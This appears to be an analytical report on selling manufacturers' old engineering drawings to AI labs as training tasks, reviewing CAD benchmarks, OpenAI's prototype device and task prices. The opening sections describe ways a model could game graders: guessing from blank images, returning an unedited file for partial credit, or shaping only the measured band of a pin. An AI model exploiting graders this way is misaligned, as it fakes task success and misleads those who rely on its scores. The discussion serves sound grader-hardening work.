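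A model can also get answers right by guessing. Zhang and colleagues replaced the pictures in their test with blank images and still recorded a score of 37.5%, partly because common parts have typical proportions. With the real pictures, the best model scored 58.7%, so much of its score may have come from the same regularities. The company could repeat every reading task with a blank image. If a model gives the right bore diameter without seeing the drawing, the task is testing its knowledge of standard sizes.

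In an editing task, the cheapest trick is to change nothing. Widening the bore of the bushing from 20 to 22 mm removes about a quarter of the metal, but the unaltered part still has an IoU of 0.74 with the correct result. Hugging Face and Zhang and colleagues both correct for this by measuring how much of the remaining gap an attempt has closed:

**corrected score = (score of the attempt − score of the unaltered part) / (1 − score of the unaltered part)**

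The unaltered bushing now gets 0, and an attempt with an IoU of 0.90 gets about 0.6. Hugging Face applies the correction only to the shape portion of its score, so a model that returns the file untouched can still score up to 0.4 for the fits and holes the edit was not meant to change. That may be acceptable in a benchmark, but in training, if the other seven attempts broke the part and scored less, the update would teach the model to leave the file alone.

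If the pin grader above measures only the first cylindrical surface it finds, a model could pass by putting a narrow band of the right diameter at one end and leaving the rest at 25.030 mm. The coarse IoU check would not catch this. Workshop inspectors avoid the problem by sliding a "go" ring, made to the largest permitted diameter, along the whole pin, and a program can do the same with a virtual ring. A "no-go" ring, made to the smallest permitted diameter, must not slide on anywhere.

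A grader therefore needs to be tested, just as the task does. *CAD-bench* tested its graders on correct parts that other people had built in different ways, and these received full marks. It also tested them on deliberate failures. A solid bar with axle holes, submitted in place of a gearbox, got 0, and a flange without its four bolt holes got 0.18. But a threaded screw with no socket in its head, which no key could turn, got 0.63. If that screw were the best of eight attempts, the training update would reward it.

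The seller also has to keep related drawings on the same side of the split between training and testing. Kou and colleagues did this for all questions from one drawing and for drawings that looked nearly alike. It matters more with an archive, where a bushing with four revisions has four almost identical sheets. If a lab trained a model on three of them and tested it on the fourth, the test would mostly measure what the model had memorized.

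### What a finished drawing leaves out

All these tasks start from an approved drawing, which shows the final design but rarely the alternatives that failed or the trouble the workshop had making the part. Zhang and colleagues, who generated their parts from published standards and expert-written rules, list undocumented design intent and hand-drawn manufacturing tolerances among the things their collection does not capture. An archive of real drawings would supply the tolerances, but the company would need other records for most of the design intent.

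| What the drawing rarely has | Where a firm may have recorded it | A question it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected versions | Superseded drawings, test reports, minutes of design meetings | Which of these two designs failed its test, and where? |
| Reasons for a change | Change notes, complaints, letters to customers | What change would stop this fault? |
| Limits of the machines | Set-up sheets, maintenance logs, inspection reports with measured values | Can this workshop hold the tolerance? |
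| Scrap | Scrap reports, rework orders, shift books | Which dimension caused most of the rejects? |

The bushing shows how much a second document can add. Its revision record has the entry "26 r6 was 26 p6" from March 1983. Suppose the change note from that month says that sleeves had begun to turn in their housings, and an inspection report gives the affected holes as 26.019 to 26.021 mm. Together they would explain the failure. The holes were near the top of their permitted range, and a p6 sleeve could be as small as 26.022 mm, too close to the size of the hole to hold firmly. A task writer could give a model the old drawing and these two documents and ask for a remedy. The grader would calculate how tight the proposed fit is at its loosest and check that the sleeve would hold. The r6 fit would pass, and so might a tighter one that the thin wall could bear.

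Inspection reports can also show how precisely a machine could work. If fifty sleeves made on one lathe at the same setting measured between 26.020 and 26.045 mm, they varied by 0.025 mm. The r6 range is only 0.013 mm wide, so no adjustment of that lathe would have brought every sleeve within it. The firm would have had to grind the sleeves, buy a better machine or sort out the bad ones. The drawing alone doesn't show this, but with the measurements, "Could this lathe have made the batch?" has a checkable answer. The question could not be answered from a report that had a tick and a signature instead of measurements.

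These records are useful only if someone can match them to the right version of the drawing. An inspection report from 1982 belongs with the p6 sheet. If it were paired with the current r6 drawing, a 26.025 mm sleeve that was within tolerance when the firm made it would look like a reject, and the grader would count the inspector's approval as a mistake. Part numbers, revision letters and dates usually identify the right version, so the company has to keep them even when it removes them from the copy that the model sees.

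## OpenAI's prototype device and the manufacturing details its model missed

AI labs have a reason to buy tasks made from old drawings only if their models lack something such tasks could teach. The best public evidence of such a gap comes from OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, a 3 November 2026 post about how its models help engineers "design, simulate, and build physical products". OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra design a small electronic device, and a factory built prototypes. OpenAI then acknowledged that the model had overlooked things the factory needed.

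### A device designed in under a week

The device lets its user talk to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It was a side project of two members of the hardware team, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), whose *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026) reports on the post. OpenAI wanted to find out whether Astra could create a device without anyone editing the design directly. The two employees could still tell the model what to change, so they may have steered it a good deal.

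OpenAI used the model to decide what the device should do. Astra then worked out its appearance, taking ideas from games, toys and OpenAI's recent work with the company Work Louder. It designed the enclosure and the internal structure that holds the parts in place, chose the electronic components, and laid out the circuit board to fit the space inside. It also produced the user interface, the firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) and the connection to Codex. The whole device is a harder test than any one of its parts because these jobs depend on one another. A taller connector, for example, may need a deeper enclosure.

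The design took less than a week. A contract manufacturer, a factory that builds products for other companies, then made a small batch of prototypes in less than a month. The design needed several rounds of review and revision before it was ready for production. OpenAI's explanation, translated from the Chinese report, was that Astra "did not always fully consider" the manufacturer's production limits, the required tolerances and the details needed for assembly. IT之家's *OpenAI展示员工“副业”硬件成果* (2026), a second Chinese report, lists the same three shortcomings. The reviews presumably dealt with these kinds of faults, but neither report gives an example or says how long the reviews took.

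The admission is fairly credible because it appears in a post that otherwise promotes OpenAI's models to engineers. But it is weak evidence, since it concerns only one device and doesn't include the number of faults.

### Why a working prototype may not be ready for production

All three shortcomings concern manufacturability, or whether a factory can make and assemble a design with the available machines, materials and budget. The figures below are typical of a small plastic device and do not describe OpenAI's device.

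The limits on a part's shape often change between the prototype and the final product because the two are made differently. A prototype enclosure may come from a 3D printer, which can build vertical walls. A factory making thousands would usually inject molten plastic into a steel mould, and the walls then need a slight slope so that the part slides out. If each wall slopes by 1°, an enclosure 20 mm deep is 0.7 mm narrower at the bottom than at the rim. A circuit board that fitted on the floor of the prototype may not fit in the moulded version.

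Parts that each pass inspection can still fail to fit together because of their tolerances. Suppose the board is 60.0 mm wide and its pocket in the enclosure is 60.2 mm wide, each with a tolerance of ±0.2 mm. The CAD model shows a gap of 0.2 mm. But the board can be as wide as 60.2 mm and the pocket as narrow as 60.0 mm, so a board can be up to 0.2 mm too wide for its pocket.

How often this happens depends on how the sizes vary. If they follow the usual bell curve, with the ±0.2 mm limits at three standard deviations, each part has a standard deviation of 0.067 mm. For the gap between them:

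**standard deviation of the gap = √(0.067² + 0.067²) = 0.094 mm**

The average gap of 0.2 mm is then 2.1 standard deviations above zero, and about 1.7% of the boards do not fit their pockets, or about 170 in a run of 10,000 devices. A batch of twenty prototypes has a 71% chance of containing no such failures, so a batch in which every board fits is weak evidence that the tolerances are right.

Assembly details are easy to miss because a CAD model shows each part in its final position but not the hand or screwdriver that put it there. Clay Tech's *A finished prototype does not mean a factory can build it instantly* (2022), a post on an engineer's blog, points out that line workers may build a different product every day and know only what is in the instructions. A design that its inventor can assemble with patience may therefore need changes before a factory can build it. The factory also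 needs criteria for which finished units to ship, and each unit needs a connector or opening that lets an inspector test it.

The blog post is about human teams. Many start-ups build a prototype, demonstrate it and raise money before consulting a factory, and Clay Tech warns that in the worst case they have to rebuild almost everything. OpenAI's model thus made a mistake common among human designers who work without a factory's advice.

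### Would old drawings have helped?

The reported faults, including the tolerances Astra missed, could have several causes. Training on old drawings, which are full of tolerances, would help with only some of those causes.

One possible cause is that the model lacked the facts. It may have had the general rule that moulded walls need a slope, but not this manufacturer's requirement of 1.5° instead of 1°. Even a very large archive from another company would not contain that requirement.

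The words "did not always" suggest another cause. If Astra sometimes considered tolerances, it could already account for them but failed to check them every time. Reinforcement learning could make the checking more reliable, because a grader can reject any design in which two parts might overlap even though each is within tolerance. This training would not require old drawings, or even real ones, because a program could generate thousands of boards and pockets with the correct answer for each.

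The products also differ. A German machine builder's archive probably consists mostly of drawings of turned, milled or cast metal parts. The r6 fit that holds a bronze bushing in its housing is little help in designing a plastic enclosure that bends when pressed, and a drawing from the 1950s cannot show how to support a USB socket.

There is still a reasonable case for the archive. A model trained on thousands of real parts might learn to account for how a part will be made, held and measured, even in products it has never seen. The effects of broad training that Barber and Denain describe make this transfer plausible, though they do not show that drawings would produce it. Labs also have ambitions well beyond desktop gadgets. An archive of machine parts is much more relevant if a customer asks for a gearbox or a press, and OpenAI's device is little evidence of how well Astra would have designed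 one.

The archive's scrap reports and inspection sheets may be more useful than its drawings for closing the reported gap, because they record what happened in production.

### Factory limits, simulation and feedback

The most direct alternative is to give the model the factory's limits before it starts. Many manufacturers publish design guides with figures such as the thinnest wall they can mould or the narrowest copper track they can make on a circuit board. An engineer can attach the guide to the request, and the model can use it without any training. If a new machine changes those limits, the factory only has to update the guide.

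Some manufacturing limits are not in any guide, because a factory notices them only when a customer's design breaks them. The factory then sends the designer a question. In Printed Circuit Design & Fab/Circuits Assembly (2026), a trade magazine, Sean Patterson recommends turning a board maker's past questions into a one-page checklist to use before releasing a design, with AI helping to sort them. These questions are a small archive that the designer already has, and they come from the factory that will make the board.

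Written limits help only if the model applies them, and Astra may have failed to do so. A program can check some of the limits and send the design back to the model until it passes. But passing rules out only the faults the program looks for, so a check for thin walls would not detect a screw that no screwdriver can reach.

Simulation can find some faults that a checklist would miss, and it doesn't require historical drawings. A program could calculate the 1.7% for the board and its pocket by drawing thousands of random pairs of sizes and counting the pairs that don't fit. Other programs predict how plastic fills a mould or whether a part can reach its place without hitting another. In reinforcement learning, a simulator can also act as the grader and score designs that nobody has built. IT之家 reports that OpenAI is doing research with Mazda's aerodynamics and crash-safety engineers, who use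 simulations of airflow and structures to look for better compromises between a car's styling, performance and cost.

A simulation's accuracy depends on the figures that go into it. If the moulded pocket varies twice as much as the designer assumed, the share of boards that don't fit rises from 1.7% to about 9%. The designer can only learn the true variation from measurements in the factory. In *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, written for the venture capital firm a16z, Christian Keil (2026) accepts that leading models can already generate CAD files, design circuit boards and choose parts. Keil regards the connection between the digital and the physical world as the harder problem and calls it "lossy", meaning that information gets lost on the way.

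Feedback from production supplies the missing measurements. A factory builds the design, records what failed, and sends the results back for the next version. The lab can also turn the failure into a training task whose answer the factory has confirmed. This is the most relevant evidence a model could get, but it arrives slowly. If each batch takes a month, one product yields at most a dozen rounds of feedback a year, and some faults appear only after years of use. The General Data Company's best argument is that an old manufacturer has already waited for such results. The lab would have to decide whether decades of records from other products are worth more than a few months of records from its own.

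### Engineers and partners as a source of knowledge

OpenAI already has access to many such records. Its hardware and infrastructure teams use ChatGPT and Codex to create and change CAD models, prepare manufacturing drawings, set up simulations and review designs, in fields including robotics and computing equipment. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that the teams' use of the models has grown 23-fold since February, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

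Whenever one of these engineers corrects a model's drawing, the company has the faulty version, the corrected one and someone who can explain the difference. Old archives rarely include all three. The reports do not mention training on these corrections, but according to 凤凰网, the faults in the device showed OpenAI where future models need to improve. OpenAI writes in the post, "We're teaching models to support that work", and gives preparing drawings as an example. An unreleased model had already scored 0.875 on BenchCAD 2.0, a test of rebuilding parts and reading circuit boards, compared with 0.594 for Astra.

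OpenAI has in-house expertise in more than one kind of product. Ten days after the post, Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers to other teams as its general-purpose models began to run robots, so the company keeps their experience. OpenAI wrote on 18 November that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models, and that it was applying the same approach to AMD's hardware. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reported that OpenAI had halved the typical development time for such a chip. Chip design suits AI models unusually well, though, because chip factories give designers detailed rules in digital form and simulators test the circuit before anyone makes it. Much of the knowledge in a mechanical workshop has never been written down as clearly.

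IT之家 reports that OpenAI is expanding its work with the motorsport team Chip Ganassi Racing and testing whether models can turn 3D scans of parts into editable CAD files and manufacturing drawings when the original design files are missing. This could reduce the need for old drawings, since a firm that still has the parts could recreate them from scans.

A scan records only one copy of a part. If a scanned bushing has an outside diameter of 26.035 mm, the scan cannot show whether the designer allowed 26.028 to 26.041 mm or some wider range. If the bushing is worn, the measured size is also misleading. The original drawing would give both the intended size and the allowed range, which is an advantage of the archive over scanning.

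Anthropic has also learned from a manufacturer. A little over a year before it published *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* on 9 November 2026, its models could not reliably lay out a circuit board. Anthropic worked with Diode Computers, which designs and makes circuit boards, to train them on simple tasks such as reading a chip's datasheet and working out which other parts the chip needs. Claude has now designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuits. The models improved in many other ways during that year, so their progress can't be attributed to the training with Diode alone. But the work does show that a lab can get suitable tasks from a current manufacturer, and chip makers generally publish the datasheets.

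OpenAI is also seeking closer ties to factories. In *Request for Proposals (RFP) U.S. Hardware Manufacturing* (2026), published in January, the company sought American partners and gave itself ten years to move a large part of its hardware production, including components and final assembly, to the United States. Under a separate agreement with OpenAI, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn will make cabling, cooling and power equipment for data centres there. These manufacturing arrangements do not necessarily give OpenAI the right to train on a factory's records, but they put its engineers in regular contact with people who can explain why a design is hard to build.

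The post of 3 November ends with an appeal to outside companies under the heading "Help shape AI for engineering and manufacturing". A manufacturer that responds could offer the lab current drawings, measurements and its engineers' time directly. To compete, The General Data Company would have to offer something that such partners do not, such as records of failures that took decades to appear, or spare the lab from dealing with many small firms.

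A lab could test whether old drawings add anything to these other sources. It would train one copy of a model on tasks from an archive and a second copy on the same number of computer-generated tasks, and leave a third unchanged. All three would design the same set of products, once with the manufacturer's design guide and once without. The manufacturer's engineers would count the corrections each design needed, without knowing which copy had produced it. If the first copy's designs needed the fewest corrections even when all three had the guide, it would have learned something from the archive that the guide and the generated tasks did not provide. No lab appears to have published such a comparison.

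## How well AI models read and produce engineering designs

Several published tests of AI models on engineering work mix three abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at the others. The first is copying an existing part as a CAD model from pictures or a full description. The second is reading a drawing to find the dimensions, tolerances and relationships between parts. The third is designing a part, which means choosing its shape and dimensions so that it works and a factory can produce it.

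### Copying a shape

BenchCAD, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, has 17,900 parts in 106 families, such as gears, springs, brackets and flanges. For each family, experts wrote a small program that generated parts by varying the dimensions. For 52 of the families, the dimensions come from published standards such as DIN 338, the German standard for twist drills. The rest are custom parts that follow similar rules of proportion but have no formal standard.

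In the main task, a model gets four pictures of a part, without dimensions, and writes a CadQuery program to rebuild it. The grader runs the program and scores the solid mainly by intersection over union (IoU). The benchmark also has 2,400 questions, which models answer once from pictures and once from the part's program. In a further 748 tasks, models edit a program.

The early results were poor. Among general models whose programs usually ran, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average IoU, only 0.279. Some parts had roughly the right shape but faced the wrong way. The researchers tested this by letting the grader rotate parts built by OpenAI's older GPT-4o before comparing them. The average IoU rose by more than 0.2 for parts sketched on a vertical plane, but by less than 0.05 for those sketched on the horizontal plane.

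The typical error was to get the outline right but leave out details. In an accompanying post, Zhang and colleagues describe missing threads and missing rounded edges. Given a bolt with a hexagonal head, GPT-5.3 built the body but left out the thread and the bevel on the head. It used an extrusion, which pulls a flat outline into a solid, in 83% of the cases that needed one. It added bevels in only 9% of the cases that needed them, and it never added rounded edges where they were needed.

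Such details can decide whether a part works. The standard DIN 2095 requires a coil spring's end turns to lie close together and be ground flat, so that the spring sits squarely on its seat. The model recognised the spring but spaced the coils evenly from end to end, so its version would look like a spring but would not sit flat.

Models did much better on the questions when they could read the part's program, with a best score of 84%, compared with 59% from pictures. Much of the difficulty was therefore in seeing the shape, and a model that couldn't count the teeth on a gear in a picture might still know a lot about gears.

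When editing parts, GPT-5.3 closed 87% of the gap between the original part and the correct edited one, far better than any general model did at rebuilding parts from pictures. The two scores measure different things, but this result fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' claim that editing is the models' weakest area. Simple changes, such as replacing one number, were nearly solved, but edits with several dependent steps remained hard. When the researchers replaced the written instruction with a picture of the finished part, every model's score fell almost to zero, because a picture gives the shape but not the numbers.

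Scores then rose quickly. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, gives BenchCAD scores of 83.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 95.9% for Astra. This is a large improvement, with the share of points lost falling from 16.7% to 4.1%. On a version of the test with three modifications, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 67.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3%. These percentages are not comparable with the IoU of 0.279 from May, and models in some later runs could also render, measure and revise their parts.

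A score of 95.9% leaves the benchmark little room to distinguish better models. Its parts and programs are also public, so a lab may have trained on them, deliberately or not. BenchCAD's project page listed a harder version with private tasks as only planned while version 2.0 was still in preparation.

Version 2.0 came out on 12 October 2026. It adds tasks in which models build parts and assemblies from dimensioned engineering drawings, and it gives the models tools in a workspace without internet access (Chen, Xia and Mao, *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, 2026). The grader still compares the result with a reference shape. On this version, Astra averaged 0.594 at its highest reasoning setting and OpenAI's newer internal model averaged 0.875, according to 凤凰网's *跳过6.1 Astra？* (2026).

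The internal model therefore lost less than a third as many points as Astra. The test was three weeks old when OpenAI published the scores. OpenAI did not name the model or say whether it was GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released later in November. The other results in this section do not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the newest models may do better than they suggest.

### Reading a drawing

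LED-BENCH, by Li and colleagues, tests models on whole sheets, using 45 mechanical, 21 architectural and 41 transport drawings. A mechanical question might require a model to find a bolt in the parts list, locate it in a section view and work out which two parts it holds together. Three AI models judge each answer, and an answer with any essential point missing or wrong gets 0. When people checked 90 answers, they agreed with the AI judges 96% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the eleven models, with 59% on the mechanical drawings and 53% on average across the three fields.

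The researchers sorted a sample of the model's errors by type. The largest group, 47%, were failures to work out how items on the sheet relate to one another. Only 12% were failures to understand a single local detail.

Even so, the average score of four models rose from 36% to 49% when the researchers gave them overlapping close-ups along with the full drawing. Some errors that looked like poor reasoning may therefore have come from print the models could not read. This gain required no training, so better software around the model may meet part of the apparent need for more drawings.

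Enlargement can also lower scores. When models picked out the region likely to contain the answer and then reread it, their average score on mechanical drawings fell from 44% to 36%, perhaps because they often picked the wrong region.

The mechanical images in LED-BENCH are fairly small, typically 1,450 pixels on the long side. An A1 sheet scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 9,900 pixels on the long side and would have to be shrunk far more. The score of 59% may therefore overstate performance on the large assembly drawings in a manufacturer's archive.

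Models scored higher on *MechVQA* than on LED-BENCH. In one of its ten question types, a model has to decide which three-dimensional view matches a flat drawing. The best model without special training, the open Chinese model GLM-4.6V, answered 79% of all questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 75%. Both are older than the models that lead the other tests. The scores may be higher partly because Kou and colleagues dropped questions on which strong models disagreed, which would have removed some of the hardest.

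Several models answered 98% of the questions about text and tables correctly. Models often scored lowest on questions about matching views, where none without special training got more than 62%. The results of both benchmarks suggest that models can usually read a number but are less reliable at working out which feature it belongs to and where that feature appears in another view.

Parametric CAD Bench v3 tests whether a model can use what it reads. In 40 of its 100 tasks, the model gets an engineering drawing and has to build the part as an editable file in FreeCAD, a free CAD program. One drawing shows a front-wheel linkage arm 56 mm long with a 3 mm hole at one end and a 2 mm hole at the other. The grader gives the result a shape score and a dimension score, each between 0 and 1, and combines them:

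**task score = 2 × shape score × dimension score / (shape score + dimension score)**

A part with a shape score of 0.5 and a dimension score of 0.3 gets 0.375 overall. If either score is 0, the task gets 0, so an accurate shape cannot make up for wrong dimensions. For parts with ten or more specified dimensions, the grader deducts 0.1 for each one that is wrong or that it cannot find.

Claude Opus 5.5, working in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, averaged 85% on the drawings, up from 63% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, with the same tool. Opus 5.5 scored above 0 on all five drawings where Opus 5 had scored 0. The weakest of the 13 combinations of model and software averaged 8%.

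Across the benchmark, 30% of attempts scored 0. Most of these failed the grader's basic requirements for shape. For example, the grader rejects a part if its overall size is off by 10% or more, or if the file does not contain a single editable solid.

These scores are a poor measure of how well models handle tolerances. The grader normally accepts a dimension within 1% of the correct value, which allows an error of 0.26 mm either way on a sleeve with a nominal diameter of 26 mm. The r6 range for the bushing is only 0.013 mm wide, so a model could get full marks for the dimensions of a sleeve that is too small to stay in its housing.

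AI models can have trouble producing parts that fit together. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026), Zou, Shen and colleagues at Zhejiang University gave GPT-6 Astra 55 cases from engineering practice, eight of which involved building CAD models from drawings. Every solid was valid in six of these eight cases. Three cases had several parts that had to fit together, and only one of the three could be assembled. In another, the parts overlapped, and in the third, missing structures and wrong dimensions prevented assembly.

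The typical errors were badly rebuilt local features and wrong dimensions where parts meet. For example, Astra got the profile of a dovetail wrong, so two solid parts would have occupied the same space. The sample is small, but it is a reason for caution about the 85% average, because a part can be nearly right by most measures and still be useless if one dimension is wrong where it meets another part.

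### Designing something that can be made

Models do worse when they have to build a part from a written description, even a complete one. On the 30 tasks of this kind in Parametric CAD Bench v3, the best average score was 55%. On another 30 tasks, in which a model builds one part and then a modified version of it, the best average was 44%, and every system scored 0 on five of them. One of the 30 begins with a round flanged housing and then requires a front plate, four bolt holes and four openings in the rear flange.

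These tasks still leave the model few design decisions. One task, a trussed plate, specifies 86 dimensions, and the difficulty is getting them all into the file. Claude Fable 5.1 did this almost perfectly. Eight of the 13 systems, including the overall leader, Opus 5.5, scored 0 because each had at least 12 dimensions wrong or missing.

On a forked connector, Fable 5.1 got all 44 dimensions right but scored only 0.42 for the task because of a low shape score. Chen, Xia and Mao acknowledge that their shape score can fall when a model divides the surface of a correct part differently, so some low scores may be due more to the grading method than to flaws in the design.

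*CADEngBench* (2026) is closer to a designer's work. For each of its 300 parts, a model has to create the part in one task and edit it in another. The graders check whether the part still rebuilds properly when its dimensions change and whether it satisfies rules for manufacture. They also simulate how the part deforms under load and compare the result with a reference part's. A bracket could look right but bend too far because its web is too thin.

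A separate set of 150 pairs of parts tests whether a model can work out how two parts join, including which faces and edges meet and how the parts can move. When models made errors, they typically found roughly the right region but chose the wrong face, edge or type of joint. Across the eight models tested, editing an existing CAD file was much easier than creating one, which is further evidence that editing is not the weakest area. Complex edits and simulated loads remained difficult.

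Zou and colleagues also tested designs made from a description of a function, such as how a mechanism should move or what load it should carry. In its 12 main text cases, six of which described a function, Astra met every listed requirement and produced 11 valid solids. But the researchers found gaps between parts that should have joined, and motion-transmitting parts with nothing holding them in place. The checklists did not cover these faults, presumably because a human engineer would know without being told that a drive shaft must be attached to something.

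Astra had similar trouble making designs that could be changed later. The researchers gave it 11 finished solids without their modelling steps and had it rebuild them as editable CAD files. Six of its files contained only valid solids. The researchers made ten changes to each of these, and 52 of the 60 changes worked. Only four of the 11 files were valid and passed every change. In one failure, making a housing deeper closed its holes because Astra had not linked them to the depth.

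Astra checked and revised its own work, but the revisions sometimes made errors worse. It was also slow, taking between 25 and 68 minutes on each drawing and 3 hours 41 minutes on the longest case in the study. Chen, Xia and Mao recorded an average of about 14 minutes and a cost of about $3 per task for the same model in OpenAI's Codex, so the time depends heavily on the task and the settings.

The table shows how far each test covers the three abilities.

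| Test | Copying a shape | Reading a drawing | Designing something that can be made |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD 1.0 | Main subject | Only pictures without dimensions | Hardly at all |
| BenchCAD 2.0 | Main subject | Yes, with dimensioned drawings | Assemblies, but compared only with a reference shape |
| Parametric CAD Bench v3 | Yes | Yes, in 40 of 100 tasks | Only dimensions and the structure of the file |
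| MechVQA | No | Main subject | Only faults visible on the drawing |
| LED-BENCH | No | Main subject | No |
| *CADEngBench* | Partly | Not a main subject | Edits, joints, simulated loads and some rules for manufacture |
| *CAD-bench* | Partly | Not a main subject | Threads, fits and moving gears |
| Zou and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in eight cases | Edits, connections and whether parts fit |

None of these tests involves a factory trying to make the part, so they mostly don't measure the kinds of faults that OpenAI reported in its prototype device. Even a score of 100% on BenchCAD would not show that a model had become better at avoiding such faults, and a large improvement might barely change its score.

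Public scores could quickly show whether training on an archive had made a model better at reading drawings, but not whether it had made the model's designs easier to manufacture.

### Evidence from training on real drawings

Kou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that real drawings can improve a model. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on their collection. They first trained it to imitate written answers with explanations, then used reinforcement learning, and tested it on drawings not used in training.

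| Type of question | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 60.2% | 76.4% | 84.9% |
| Text and tables | 88.6% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Faults in a drawing | 62.9% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| How parts fit together | 22.0% | 40.0% | 84.0% |
| Matching views | 20.0% | 44.0% | 64.0% |

The trained model scored higher than much larger models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 77%. Reinforcement learning helped most with the hardest group of questions, raising the score from 53% to 75%, compared with a rise from 92% to 94% on the easiest group. These gains are encouraging for The General Data Company, which says it sells tasks for this kind of training.

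But the experiment does not isolate the value of the drawings. Stronger AI models supplied many of the answers, so the small model may have learned partly from those models. It may also have learned what kinds of questions to expect, since the training and test questions came from the same process. Kou and colleagues did not train a second copy on computer-generated drawings, so it is unclear how much of the gain required real ones.

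The model's small size is another reason for caution, because a lab's best model would start from a higher level and might gain much less. Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model from the same family, scored 76.5% without this training, almost exactly what the small model scored after imitation. The drawings were also published ones, which are usually cleaner and closer to the standards than a factory's working copies.

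CReFT-CAD, a method for training models to reason about several views of an object, is weaker evidence of how well models read drawings of machine parts. Niu and colleagues published it in 2025 with TriView2CAD, a large collection that Li and colleagues list as three-view drawings of bridge piers. Reading those drawings requires some of the same skill in matching views, but bridge piers have no press fits or ground surfaces, so even a large gain on TriView2CAD would not show that a model had become better at reading gearbox drawings.

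Joglekar and colleagues found lower scores on hand-dimensioned drawings, which suggests that generated drawings are an imperfect substitute. But a few hundred new drawings might be enough to fix this, and a lab could pay engineers to produce them.

### Evidence from training on generated parts

Models have also improved a great deal without real drawings. Zhang and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on a mixture of their own generated parts and parts from other collections. Its average IoU on BenchCAD rose from 0.003 to 0.752, compared with 0.279 for the best general model at the time. The comparison favours the small model because its training covered the same families of parts and the way the test orients them. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to copy shapes from generated parts.

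In a further experiment, which bears directly on the value of an archive, the same researchers left ten of the 106 families out of the training and tested the model on those ten. After reinforcement learning, the model had an IoU of 0.757 on the families it had trained on but only 0.464 on the ten it had not. A model trained on all 106 families reached 0.761 on the same ten.

More training on familiar parts did not make up for a lack of variety. This supports the founders' argument, because manufacturers with unusual products may have kinds of parts that no public collection covers. But the missing families were computer-generated, and once an expert has written a program for a family, the program can produce as many examples as a lab wants. A lab may therefore need an archive mainly to find out which kinds of parts exist, which would take a few good examples of each kind rather than every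 drawing.

Earlier work suggests the same. CAD-Recode, a model that turns scanned points into CAD programs, learned from a million generated programs that only draw outlines and extrude them. A successor, cadrille, added reinforcement learning and other kinds of input. Zhang and colleagues report that cadrille reached an IoU of 92% on the simple parts in DeepCAD and 85% on the Fusion 360 Gallery, a collection of human-designed parts.

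On BenchCAD, however, cadrille scored an IoU of only 0.07, although some of the drop may come from differences in how the benchmarks orient and scale parts. CADEvolve, a related model, scored 0.75. It was trained on about 1.3 million programs that were created with help from an AI model and used a wider range of operations. The comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that training on more varied generated parts can remove much of the weakness left by training on simple ones.

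Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have used archives from family manufacturers to achieve its models' gains on BenchCAD and Parametric CAD Bench, but either could have bought drawings without disclosing it. The gains are therefore evidence, but not proof, that a lack of such archives has not held the models back much in copying shapes and reading clean drawings.

### Untested questions about archives

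The published evidence suggests that the founders' bet is weakest for ordinary drawings of ordinary parts, because models are quickly getting better at reading these drawings and can practise building such parts with an almost unlimited supply of generated examples. The bet is stronger for records of how parts fitted, failed and changed, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether such records help.

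No one appears to have published results from training a model on one manufacturer's archive. Such an experiment would need a strong current model as well as old drawings, because a gain of 25 percentage points in a small model from 2025 does not indicate what a lab would gain from the same material in late 2026.

It is also unclear whether learning to read drawings makes a model a better designer. Kou and colleagues tested their model on questions about drawings, and Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on rebuilding shapes. Neither group checked whether the training led to designs with sensible tolerances or fewer assembly problems. If learning to read drawings does not improve design, reading tasks from an archive would mainly help customers who want AI to read their old drawings, which is a useful product but a much smaller one than an AI engineer.

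The number of drawings a lab needs is unknown. Kou and colleagues used about 3,300 in all, and they did not report how the score would have changed with 300 or 30,000. If the gains level off after a few thousand varied drawings, a lab could get most of the benefit from a handful of firms, and owners who offered their archives later would have little bargaining power.

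## What AI labs pay for tasks and who else buys company records

AI labs typically pay $200 to $2,000 for a training task, according to a January 2026 essay by Barber and Denain. They questioned 18 unnamed people at labs and at start-ups that build environments. The range came from a founder who sells environments and would gain if buyers expected high prices, but a researcher at one of the newer labs confirmed it.

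The range is eleven months old, but more recent Chinese prices are similar. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅, reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's actions in a program. A record of a complete piece of work can cost around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). The comparison is loose because these prices are for records, not finished tasks with graders.

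Neither source gives a price for a task made from an engineering drawing. Most of the tasks Barber and Denain describe involve coding, mathematics or office work, and a lab might value a drawing task quite differently.

### What makes a task expensive

Harder tasks cost more. One founder told Barber and Denain that a price of $20,000 was possible but rare. Such prices come up for especially complex software engineering tasks. Harder tasks based on drawings should also cost more, because an engineer can write a question about the diameter of a bushing in minutes, while a task to redesign a gearbox, with a grader that checks every fit, could take days.

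Suppliers also charge for the environment. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. A copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads the cost. A supplier of drawing tasks has less to build because programs such as FreeCAD already exist, so its price would depend more on the drawings and the graders.

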